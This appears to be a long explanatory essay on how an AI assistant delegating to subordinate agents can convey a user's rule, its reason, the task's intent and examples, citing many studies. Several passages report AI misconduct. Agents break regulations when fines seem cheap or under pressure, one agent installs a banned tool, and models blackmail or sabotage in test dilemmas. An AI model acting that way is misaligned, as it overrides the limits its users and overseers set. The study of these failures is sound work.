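| Instruction | Recognise equality | Desire only humanity's benefit | Prefer human control | Minimise assumptions about the user | Show caution |
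|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Narrow | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Broad | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Omitted case | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Negative implication | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Surplus meaning | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Most instructions increased agreement, but none worked best for every rule. Without an instruction, entropy averaged 0.67 across the five rules. The surplus-meaning instruction reduced it to 0.52, the lowest of the twelve, while the narrow and broad instructions reduced it to 0.58 and 0.59. For the rule about human control, the broad and omitted-case instructions left slightly more disagreement than no instruction, though the differences are close to the margin of error.

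An instruction can also make models disagree where they previously agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, every instruction in the table lowered average disagreement. But in the minority of conversations where the models initially agreed, most instructions increased disagreement, and by more per conversation than they reduced it in the rest.

Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.40, is what five readers would produce if they split 4 to 1 in 55% of cases and agreed in the rest. The instructions often changed the models' verdicts as well as how far they agreed. The narrow and broad instructions in particular reversed many judgements.

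Adding "Read this rule narrowly" to a brief therefore helps little. It would make subordinates somewhat more consistent, but under the narrow reading they would consistently leave the robbed customer uninformed. An instruction on how to read rules makes more sense for a long list that the delegator can't go through one by one. When there is only one rule and the delegator knows what it covers, the delegator should explain that in the brief.

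### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy was to change the rule's text. He and his colleagues chose five rules on which Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts varied especially widely across the twelve reading instructions. A smaller model then proposed revisions. In one method, it received three difficult conversations and wrote ten candidates per round, and the software kept the one that produced the least disagreement. In the other, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, rewarding revisions that produced agreement and stayed close to the original text.

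For the best revisions, entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell to nearly zero:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respect freedom of thought, religion and expression | Contain nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.32 | 0.05 |
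| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Three of the five revisions turned a duty into a prohibition. This removes the question of whether silence breaks the rule, which fits the explanation for why the equality rule was so divisive. It also changes what the rule requires, since a neutral description of slavery satisfies "not promote or condone" but arguably not "discourage and oppose".

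Seven people compared the revisions with the originals. Most of them thought each revision in the table had kept the original meaning, but other revisions did worse, especially those from the first method. A model that rewrites a rule to fit a few cases can tie the rule to the details of those cases. For example, the first method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original "song or rhyme" promoting safe behaviour, presumably because some of the difficult conversations were about songs.

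Even a sensible rewrite of principles can increase agreement without getting much closer to what people want. Clifford and colleagues had models rewrite principles using examples where each principle had succeeded or failed. They compared two ways of applying the same list, a model's overall judgement and a simple majority vote over the separate principles. After the rewrite, the two methods agreed 78% of the time, up from 73%. The majority vote matched people's preferences 65% of the time, up from 61%, but the overall judgement improved only from 64.5% to 65.5%. More consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule reflects its author's intent, as He and colleagues also warn.

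A delegator has an advantage over both experiments, because it has read the conversation. It can settle the meaning from what the user said and doesn't have to search for whatever wording produces agreement. For the support backlog, it could keep the user's sentence and write underneath:

> As I understand the rule, don't start any email, call or message to a current or former customer until 9:00 on Friday. The user has approved one reply to a customer who wrote in, so draft such replies and send the drafts to me. Don't close tickets, because closing one sends the customer a survey.

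The delegator quotes the user's sentence and explains below it which actions, people and times the rule covers, and what to do about a message that no agent writes. Each detail should come from the conversation or be a cautious guess that the delegator labels as a guess. For instance, if the user never mentioned 9:00, the delegator should say that it chose the hour. The subordinate has some chance of noticing a mistake in the explanation because it can also read the user's own sentence.

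### Asking about cases, not about clarity

A delegator can check a rule for ambiguity before sending it, but *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a model how ambiguous a text is works poorly. The paper's alternative, DELTA, measures how much readers disagree when they apply the text to concrete cases.

For each case, every reader says whether the text permits it and whether the text prohibits it. A reader who says the text permits the case and doesn't prohibit it scores 1. The reverse scores 0. A reader who answers no to both scores 0.5, because the text doesn't settle the case for them. If x is the average score across readers, the disagreement for that case is 4x(1 − x), and the text's DELTA score is the average disagreement over all cases.

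Suppose three of five readers think the Friday rule permits the invoice reply and two think the rule prohibits it. Then x = 0.6, and the disagreement is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. A 4 to 1 split gives 0.64. These values are close to the entropies for the same splits, but the two measures differ when readers can't tell. If all five think the rule neither permits nor prohibits the satisfaction survey, x = 0.5 and DELTA gives the maximum score of 1. If those readers had to answer yes or no and all said yes, the entropy would be 0, and the rule would look perfectly clear.

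The researchers tested DELTA on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies. For each policy they recruited 30 people, divided evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also ran an automated version in which GPT-5 invented the cases and the readers' identities, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as each reader. The automated scores ranked the policies in a similar order to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.48 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship). When a model rated ambiguity directly, its ratings had a much weaker relationship with the human scores, even when the prompt told it to imagine situations in which people might disagree.

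Direct ratings did even worse on 20 policies that the researchers wrote so that the apparent clarity of the wording was misleading. Ten were meant to make simulated readers agree, and ten to make them disagree. DELTA ranked the first ten as the least ambiguous, while both kinds of direct rating put the policies in nearly the reverse order. A model that rates a text directly seems to respond to how decisive the text sounds, and a rule like "Do not contact customers until Friday" sounds very decisive.

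The evidence for DELTA is still modest. The correlation was a moderate 0.48 in one subject area, and the researchers built the misleading policies specifically to expose the weakness of direct ratings. They acknowledge that someone could build similar examples against DELTA. Its scores are also relative, so a score of 0.3 has no fixed meaning outside a particular set of cases and readers.

A delegator can borrow the practice of asking about concrete cases and letting the reader answer that the rule doesn't settle them. It doesn't need the full setup, which typically used 30 simulated readers and 50 to 60 cases. Its problem is also simpler, because a brief only has to convey one user's meaning to one subordinate, whereas university policies have to work for people who hold opposing views.

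### Why copies of one model can agree and be wrong

If a delegator checks a rule by asking several fresh copies of its own model what the rule means, their agreement is weak evidence that they have understood the user.

Across five different models, the equality rule was the most disputed of all 56 rules. But when He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B the twelve reading instructions, its verdicts on that rule were more stable than on any other. Testing with that model alone would have wrongly suggested that the rule was the clearest of the 56.

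Copies of a model also vary less than people do. In their first experiment, Nunes and colleagues gave the same cases to 240 instances of each model, after adjusting the randomness of the output to match human variation as closely as possible. Within each case, the answers of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o still varied only about half as much as people's (standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.57, against 1.16). If three copies answer that a survey doesn't count as contact, the delegator has some evidence of the model's default reading, but not three independent opinions.

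The delegator may read the rule differently from fresh copies of the same model. It saw the user approve the invoice reply, so the rule may seem perfectly clear to it, while the copies all settle on the same different reading. The entropy of the copies' readings would then be 0, even though they were all wrong.

Asking different models is a better test of whether the wording is ambiguous, but different models can make the same mistake. All five models in the 2025 study leaned in the same direction on average. To find out whether a subordinate has understood a rule, the delegator has to compare its answers with what the user said or would say, for example on cases the user has already decided.

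Copies of the same model still don't always agree. Clifford and colleagues found 81% agreement within a model, so two subordinates with identical briefs could easily treat customers differently. Most copies could also share a wrong reading while a few depart from it unpredictably.

### Ambiguity that people left open on purpose

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that ambiguity is often useful and that models remove it without anyone noticing. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion people would normally have to settle the meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it asked ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

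People also settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ in three ways. Many people ask the same model, so its preferred reading spreads widely. Users tend to treat its output as the answer, whereas they might treat a colleague's opinion as a starting point. Courts and other institutions usually have identifiable decision-makers and ways to appeal, which are missing when a model chooses a meaning.

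Delegation could make this worse. Imagine that the sales and legal departments both accepted "Do not contact customers until Friday" because each found its own reading acceptable, and planned to discuss difficult cases as they arose. The assistant writes a precise definition into its brief, and its subordinates follow the definition and pass it on to theirs. By Thursday, forty tickets have been handled according to one department's reading, though nobody in either department chose that reading or saw it being chosen.

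An agent has to act on some reading of an ambiguous rule. If a customer's question is waiting, an agent that answers it is treating replies as permitted, and one that leaves it until Friday is treating them as forbidden. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of the kinds of harm they describe.

Dong and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that vague proposals help opposing groups agree. In four online public consultations, one in Taiwan and three in Austria, more ambiguous statements didn't attract significantly more support across the two main opinion groups. In a separate British experiment, people were less likely to agree strongly with more ambiguous statements, and opposition barely changed. These are correlations from public debates and may not apply to two departments in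 a company. They also don't measure another benefit of open wording, which is that it lets people adapt a rule to situations they hadn't foreseen.

The concern is most convincing when the assistant chooses a reading silently. An assistant can act on one reading of "contact" without presenting it as the user's decision. It can define the word only for the cases the task will raise, prefer a reading whose results can still be undone, and tell the user which reading it chose. If it holds a draft until Friday, the two departments can still disagree about whether to send it.

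## Passing on the purpose of the task and the reason for a rule

A definition of "contact" covers the cases the assistant thought of while writing the brief. In other cases, the subordinate has to work out what the user would want. It can do this better if it knows both the purpose of the task, which is the result the user wants, and the reason for the rule, which is why the user limited how the agent may do the work.

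The instruction to deal with the support backlog could have more than one purpose. The support team may be moving to new software on Monday, and somebody will have to copy every open ticket by hand. In that case, most of the job is closing duplicates and abandoned tickets. Or the user may be worried about customers who can't use the product, in which case fixing the fault behind forty tickets is worth more than closing thirty duplicates.

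The subordinate can't work out from either intent whether the satisfaction survey may go out on Wednesday. If anything, knowing about the move to new software makes a mistake more likely, because it gives the subordinate a good reason to close tickets, and every closed ticket triggers a survey. Knowing the intent helps it choose among permitted actions, but the subordinate needs the reason for the rule to know which actions are permitted.

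### How the reason reverses the answers

At least two reasons would fit the rule "Do not contact customers until Friday" equally well. The company's lawyers might be checking what it may say about a data leak, and the user wants silence until they finish on Friday. Or customers might have complained about too many messages, and the user promised them a quiet week. The table shows which of the five actions from the support backlog each reason counts against.

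| Case | The lawyers are checking | Customers complained |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the invoice question | No objection, if the reply doesn't touch on the leak | No objection, since the customer asked |
| Posting a notice about the data leak | Forbidden, since this is what the lawyers are checking | Allowed, since it reaches nobody's inbox |
| Letting the satisfaction survey go out | Allowed, since it says nothing about the leak | Forbidden, since it is one more unwanted message |
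| Phoning the customer during the robbery | Unclear, especially if the thief used leaked data | No objection |
| Sending an offer to the former customer | No objection | Probably forbidden |

The answers for the notice and the survey are reversed between the two columns. The rule's wording is the same in both, so the subordinate can't tell which column applies, even from an exact copy of the rule. Without a stated reason, it uses its default reading. He and colleagues found that this reading is broad for many models, so the subordinate would be serving whatever purpose it imagined the rule to have.

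It is unclear whether the notice and the survey count as "contact", but the reason for the rule can settle that. The invoice reply and the phone call are contact in the ordinary sense, so the rule's wording forbids them even though the reason for it may not apply. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether the wording or the reason should take precedence in such cases.

### Vehicles in the park

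In 1958, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated in the *Harvard Law Review* how much of a rule's meaning comes from its words. In "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals", Hart imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. The words don't settle those cases, so a judge has to consider something else, such as what the rule is supposed to achieve.

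Fuller's reply, "Positivism and Fidelity to Law", argues that words alone don't settle even the core cases. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles bans the memorial. Fuller also imagines a rule against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but isn't asleep yet. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, though the man with the pillow is surely the one it was meant to stop.

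On Hart's view, the subordinate needs the rule's reason to decide about the survey and the status-page notice. On Fuller's view, it also needs the reason to decide about the phone call, because it can't tell what the rule forbids without knowing what the rule is for.

Giving the reason for a rule narrows its possible readings, but it doesn't settle cases the rule-maker hasn't decided. Hart later pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that people who make rules can't foresee every case, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. Those who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet, for example, may never have weighed the quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Likewise, the user may never have considered the robbery. If the thief is using leaked data, somebody has to weigh the legal risk of a phone call against the customer's savings, and an agent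 can't tell from "the lawyers are checking" how to weigh them.

Frederick Schauer makes the best case for following a rule's wording. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he discusses a restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy the diners. Nunes and colleagues later gave models a similar rule. The ban keeps out some dogs that wouldn't annoy anyone and doesn't cover other things that annoy diners. But if the staff judge each dog on its behaviour, they are applying only the reason, and the ban adds nothing. Schauer thinks a real rule has force even in cases where its reason doesn't apply.

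Following a rule even where its reason doesn't seem to apply can make sense, because people make mistakes about when a reason applies. A strict rule will give some bad results, but it may prevent more than it causes, and others can plan around it. How strict it should be depends largely on how much its author trusts the judgement of whoever applies it.

In the case of the lawyers' ban, the user may have forbidden all contact because agents can't tell which replies are legally safe. A customer who asks about a strange invoice may be describing fraud that began with the leak, without knowing it. A subordinate that replies because it thinks "this is only about an invoice" is making the judgement the user didn't want it to make.

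Lawyers haven't settled the matter. Many American judges start from the ordinary meaning of the text, an approach called textualism, though Schneider and Anastasopoulos note that critics dispute that its principles are neutral. A delegator can leave the general question open as long as it tells the subordinate which approach to take with this rule.

### Commander's intent

Armed forces have long had to explain purposes to subordinates who will be out of reach when plans change. *Warfighting* (1997), the US Marine Corps' statement of its basic doctrine, divides a mission into a task, the action to take, and an intent, the purpose of that action. The intent matters more, because events can make the task pointless while the purpose remains. For example, a unit may have orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross a river. If the enemy starts to cross at a ford two miles upstream, a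 commander who knows only the task will stay at the bridge, while one who knows the purpose will probably try to stop the crossing.

Under the doctrine, commanders should also understand the intent at least two levels above their own. In the standard format for US Army orders, the writer states the mission and intent of the headquarters one and two levels up.

Two levels of purpose are enough for the assistant's own subordinate, which would learn both the assistant's purpose and the user's. But if that subordinate delegates in turn, the new agent would learn only the subordinate's purpose and the assistant's. Copying the user's purpose into every brief, however long the chain, works better. Sharma and Shah (2026) propose something similar in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, where each delegation includes the original intent and the policy obligations. They describe an architecture and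 give no test results, but a delegator that already attaches a list of pinned rules could simply add the user's statement of purpose to it.

The military comparison is limited because officers share years of training, so they understand far more from a two-sentence statement of intent than a stranger would. The intent also gives them latitude over the task without releasing them from prohibitions. A commander may leave the bridge for the ford but must still follow the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force. Likewise, the wish to help customers who can't use the product may justify repairing a fault instead of answering tickets one by one, but not emailing those customers on Tuesday.

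Some people in defence want to command AI agents in the same way. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a Pentagon innovation unit that offered a $100 million prize for software that takes orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Davidovic thinks this is dangerous where lives are at stake. An agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would set its own sub-goals and reorder them when a new radar track appeared, without waiting for a human. The commander would still choose the goal, but the agent would decide what the goal required at each moment.

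Delegating work on a support backlog involves the same trade-off as giving orders on a battlefield. When the assistant passes on a purpose instead of a list of permitted actions, its subordinates must interpret that purpose.

### Whether models use a reason

A stated reason affects models' verdicts, at least on invented cases like those Nunes and colleagues wrote. The researchers reran their first experiment with four newer, cheaper models (Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) and varied the prompt and the answer scale. The rule's wording and its purpose both affected the verdicts throughout, and the estimated effect of wording was about twice as large.

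How much weight the wording and the purpose each get depends on the model. In a version with instructions to take time to reflect, Claude 3 Opus classified 98% of the cases that violated only the rule's wording as violations, and 24% of those that violated only its purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for 70% and 49%. Both models are old, but the difference shows how two subordinates given the same rule and the same reason could still disagree about whether the rule was broken.

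These experiments don't show how much difference adding a reason makes, because every case included one. The models also judged someone else's actions, which is easier than noticing during a task that a rule applies.

Few studies seem to have directly compared a prompted rule with and without its reason. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the clearest of them, tested a single rule added to the end of the instruction files for 86 coding tasks. The rule told the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. It was worded in four ways. One was a direct order, and another was the same order followed by the reason, that the company's audit system uses the marker to find functions that agents have touched. The other two began with "If you add or modify" and "Never add or modify". Each agent attempted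 every task three times with each wording, and a session counted as compliant only if every function had the comment.

| Agent | Direct order | Order with reason | "If you…" | "Never…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

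Including the reason for the rule did not change Opus 5's compliance, lowered Sonnet 5's by 22 percentage points and raised gpt-oss-120b's by 14. These results are too inconsistent to support a general policy. Tsuchida and colleagues also tested only one sentence per style, so the differences may come from those particular sentences. The version with the reason was longer, which may also have affected the results.

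More importantly for a delegator, this rule leaves almost nothing to interpret. An agent can tell which functions it has changed without knowing about the audit system, so the reason could only have affected how willing or likely it was to comply. A better test for briefs would use a rule like the Friday one and count how often subordinates handled the survey and the notice correctly when given the lawyers' reason, the complaints, or no reason.

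The other two columns are useful in the meantime because a delegator might fold the reason into the rule as a condition, for example "If a message might touch on the leak, don't send it." In all three combinations where style made a clear difference, agents followed the "if" wording less often than either version of the direct order. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks such a rule more easily because it must first notice that the condition applies. It is probably safer to leave the user's sentence unchanged and put the reason after it.

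The "never" wording also did badly with Sonnet 5, and the Friday rule is a ban. The delegator shouldn't rewrite the ban, but it can add what to do instead, such as saving replies as drafts. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on governing agents, gives the same advice. It also recommends attaching a reason to every rule, on the grounds that people comply more consistently with rules they understand, but Sonnet 5's result is a reason not to assume the same of models.

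A subordinate that understands a rule may still not carry it out. *ICLWorld* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents have to pick up a rule from their context and apply it on a computer or with a robot. It also asked agents about the rule before they acted. On tasks that showed the rule in a video, they identified it but failed to execute it in 53% to 69% of cases. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every question about the robot tasks correctly but succeeded in only 5.9% of the runs. Robot tasks are difficult anyway, so many of these failures may have had little to do with rules. But a delegator that gives the reason for a rule, and gets back a correct explanation of it, still can't be sure that the subordinate will follow it.

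### What training with reasons shows

The best results from giving reasons come from training, which changes the model itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to reach its goal. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

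They then generated new responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values. Training on the best set of these cut the rate to about 3%. A different set, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did as well as a set of dilemmas 28 times its size, and also improved the model's behaviour on a broader test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

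The experiment tested training, so it doesn't prove that a brief should explain its rules. Training adjusts a model through thousands of examples, while a brief adds a sentence to its context. The reasons in the transcripts were the assistant's explanations of its own choices, not a user's explanation of a rule, and they concerned values that apply nearly everywhere. The subordinate could not have learned from training that the lawyers will finish on Friday, because that is a fact about one company in one week.

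Training results don't always carry over to other situations, either. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios much like the test, it misbehaved less on that test but no less on separate automated audits. In early results from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misbehaving AI.

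Explanations can even get in the way of learning. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained small models on Chinese language tasks. The smallest model scored an average of 73.4 when trained on answers alone, and 68.1 when an explanation followed each answer. Most ways of adding explanations did worse than answers alone, though explanations helped on kinds of task missing from the training. Explaining an answer is different from giving the reason for a rule. Still, explanations helped with unfamiliar cases in both studies, and the purpose of including a reason in a brief is to help with cases nobody foresaw.

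### When a reason becomes an excuse

A subordinate that knows why a rule exists can also argue that the rule doesn't matter in a particular case. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested something close to this with twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant. A state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for the order, and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

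When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and gave no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. With a large fine and a likely audit, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for being late.

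A fine is the penalty for breaking a rule, not the rule's purpose, which here was presumably to protect the environment. The experiment is therefore a warning about explanations that give the subordinate a figure to weigh against its task. "The lawyers are checking what we may say" is a safer reason than "a premature statement could cost us $2,000 in legal fees", since a subordinate might decide that clearing the backlog is worth $2,000.

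A subordinate can also use the purpose of a task as an excuse to break a rule. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful and improve the system, and a specific instruction not to install a certain tool. After someone forwarded it material that made the general instruction more prominent, the agent acted despite the ban. This is a single incident, but this kind of conflict is common. A subordinate that learns how badly the user wants the backlog cleared has a stronger motive to treat the Friday rule as minor.

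Leaving out the reason wouldn't remove the problem, because a model can invent excuses of its own. The delegator can instead say how much the reason may do:

- **It is only background.** "Follow the user's words even where the reason doesn't seem to apply."
- **It settles open cases.** "Use the reason where the wording leaves a case unclear. It doesn't permit anything the wording forbids."
- **It can override the words.** "If following the words would defeat the reason, follow the reason."

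Unless the user has said otherwise, the subordinate should normally use the reason for a rule only to settle cases the rule leaves open. It can then deal with the survey and the notice, but whether to phone the robbed customer is still up to whoever has authority to make exceptions. If the user chose a blunt rule because nobody should be judging individual cases, as with the lawyers, the reason should have little part in how the subordinate applies the rule.

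A statement of priority seems to help some models much more than others. Okamoto and colleagues tested agents under pressure from users, such as a tight budget or a claim that the manager had approved an exception, then added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to follow all laws and regulations whatever the user asked. Averaged over nine forms of pressure, at the two lowest levels of enforcement, compliance rose by 76 percentage points for Grok 4.1 Fast, 54 for Gemini and only 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. An urgent deadline remained hard to resist, and only Qwen 3.5 Flash recovered fully. The figures won't transfer exactly to a user's rule in a brief, because the line concerned laws. But a subordinate working through a backlog is always under some time pressure, so if a mistake would be serious, the delegator should also take away the tool for sending messages.

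An agent's excuses for breaking a rule are easy to spot when it writes them down. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation it was about to break. A delegator can therefore ask its subordinate to report whenever it used the reason for a rule to decide what the rule allowed.

### Reasons that the delegator guesses

Users often give a rule without a reason, as in the running example. Suppose the assistant assumes that the lawyers are behind the rule because the leak came up earlier in the conversation, and states this as fact in the brief. The real reason is that customers had complained. The subordinate then lets the survey go out to people who were promised a quiet week, and holds back a status page notice that the user would have wanted.

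If the assistant had given no reason, a cautious subordinate might have held both and asked about them. Given a false reason, it was confident and got both wrong. Delegators do make this kind of mistake. GPT-5, for example, told its subordinate to look up a song when the user had asked about a novel.

To avoid this, the assistant can ask the user, which its subordinate usually can't do. If the user isn't available, it can tell the subordinate that the reason is its own inference and what the inference is based on. It can also work out what each plausible reason would forbid and have the subordinate avoid all of it. Here that means holding both the notice and the survey until the user answers. This delays the work a little, but sending a survey late is easier than recalling one.

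A brief might then read:

> The user wants customers to be able to use the product again, so start with the faults that affect the most people. The user's rule is "Do not contact customers until Friday", but they haven't said why. I think lawyers are checking what we may say about a data leak, because the user mentioned the leak this morning, but customers may instead have complained about too many messages. Whichever reason is right, don't do anything the rule's wording forbids. Until I find out, also post nothing on the status page and close no tickets, since closing one sends a survey.

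The first sentence states the intent, and the rest separates the user's words from the assistant's guesses. If the user later confirms one of the reasons, the assistant can send a correction, and the subordinate will know which of its instructions depended on the guess.

### Secret reasons and long briefs

That brief also tells the subordinate about the leak, which the lawyers may want to keep quiet. A subordinate that drafts replies to customers could easily disclose it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues found that even a direct instruction not to reveal something occasionally fails. A delegator that attaches the reason to every brief will also share it with agents that only look up customer orders.

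The delegator can often withhold the reason for a rule and pass on only what follows from it. For example, it can write, "Surveys may go out, but post nothing on the status page, and send me any ticket that mentions passwords, strange invoices or account security." This gives the subordinate most of what it needs without mentioning lawyers or a leak. However, the list of topics hints at the secret, and the subordinate won't know how to handle cases the list doesn't cover. It should return those cases to the delegator instead of guessing. If there are likely to be many of them, the work depends too much on the secret, and the delegator should do it itself.

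The reason in Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment was eleven words long, so reasons of that length for sixteen rules would add fewer than 200 words to a brief. The demand on the subordinate's attention is a bigger concern than the space, because judges became more lenient when they had to apply many rules at once, and a reason for every rule makes a long list longer.

Many rules can be passed on without a reason. If the user says "Save all drafts in the folder called Review", the subordinate will put them in the same place whatever the user's motive was. To find the rules that do need a reason, the delegator can think of a second plausible reason for each rule and check whether it would change what the subordinate should do in likely cases. A second reason changes most of the five answers for the Friday rule, so it is worth adding a sentence that gives the actual reason.

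## Passing on examples of the rule applied

A subordinate that knows the reason for a rule still has to work out what that reason implies in each case. The delegator can do some of this work in advance by adding examples, each a concrete case with the right answer.

Suppose the invoice reply that the user approved was for a customer who asked on Tuesday why her invoice showed the same charge twice. An hour later the assistant finds the same double charge on the account of a customer who hasn't noticed it, and the user says to leave him until Friday. The two messages would be about the same fault but differ in who wrote first, so the two decisions show a subordinate where the user draws the line. A definition such as "contact means messages that we start" could do that too, but only if the assistant has realised that who wrote first is what matters. Passing on the cases gives the subordinate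 the user's actual decisions even when the assistant has misunderstood the principle behind them.

### Four kinds of example

| Kind | For the Friday rule | What it conveys | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | Emailing every customer about new prices: not before Friday | The ordinary meaning of the rule | The subordinate would have got it right anyway |
| Opposite pair | A double charge the customer asked about: reply. The same charge, not yet noticed: wait | Which detail decides the matter | The two cases may differ in more than one detail |
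| Exception | Somebody is emptying a customer's account: phone the customer | That the wording isn't always final | The subordinate may stretch it to anything urgent |
| Past decision | On Tuesday the user read the draft reply about the invoice and said to send it | What the user decided, and on what facts | The user may have meant it for one email only |

(The exception assumes that the user has approved such calls, which in the running example is still open.)

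A delegator can invent examples of the first three kinds, but a past decision must be real. It needs a date because the user may have changed the rule since. If the user says on Wednesday that nobody may write to any customer, the date shows that Tuesday's approval no longer counts. The example must also include the circumstances. The user had read the particular draft they approved, so the approval doesn't show that the subordinate may send replies nobody has checked.

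Invented examples should stay distinguishable from real ones. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), which turns written policies into safeguards for agents, has a model collect the examples in a policy document. The model must not invent anything, and for each example it must copy the exact source sentence and mark whether the example follows or breaks the instruction.

### How a model gets a rule out of examples

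A language model predicts how a text continues. If its context contains several cases, each followed by an answer, its prediction for a new case depends on what the earlier ones seem to have in common. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model, so the subordinate keeps nothing from the examples once its context is gone.

The trouble is that any set of examples fits more than one rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine somebody who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 plus 57. All their past sums fit addition, but they also fit an operation that Kripke calls "quus":

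x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Nothing in the past sums shows that the answer is 125 rather than 5. Likewise, the two invoice decisions fit the rule "answer people who wrote first", but they also fit "answer women" and "answer before three o'clock". A model will usually find the sensible pattern, as people do, but stating the rule in a sentence excludes the silly ones more reliably than adding five more examples would.

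However, stating a rule doesn't ensure that a model can apply it. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a list were positive. They told it to assume so, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and moderately long lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. In another test, they supplied a digit-by-digit procedure for addition. The same model got 82% of five-digit sums right and none of the 35-digit ones. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39%, and it had followed the procedure correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums. The procedure still helped Qwen3-32B, which got only 26% of 35-digit sums right when asked simply for the answer.

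Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and arithmetic isn't much like deciding whether a survey counts as contact, but the repetition may carry over. A subordinate with forty tickets has to apply the Friday rule forty times, and getting the first three right is weak evidence that it will get the last three right. The gap that *ICLWorld* found between identifying a rule and carrying it out also appears in a current model, GPT-6 Astra, which identified the rule 97.3% of the time on computer tasks but succeeded in only 57.7% of the runs.

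### Rules alone, examples alone, or both

Content moderation is a good place to compare rules with examples, because platforms have both long written policies and many past decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged each one by hand. They gave models either the written policy or a set of Bluesky's earlier decisions, ten for each kind of violation plus ten safe posts. The scores below are for Gemini 3.5, the strongest model. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were unsafe with the share of unsafe posts that the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

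| Posts | F1 with the full policy | F1 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Already moderated by Bluesky | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Similar to moderated posts, but not moderated | 0.83 | 0.84 |

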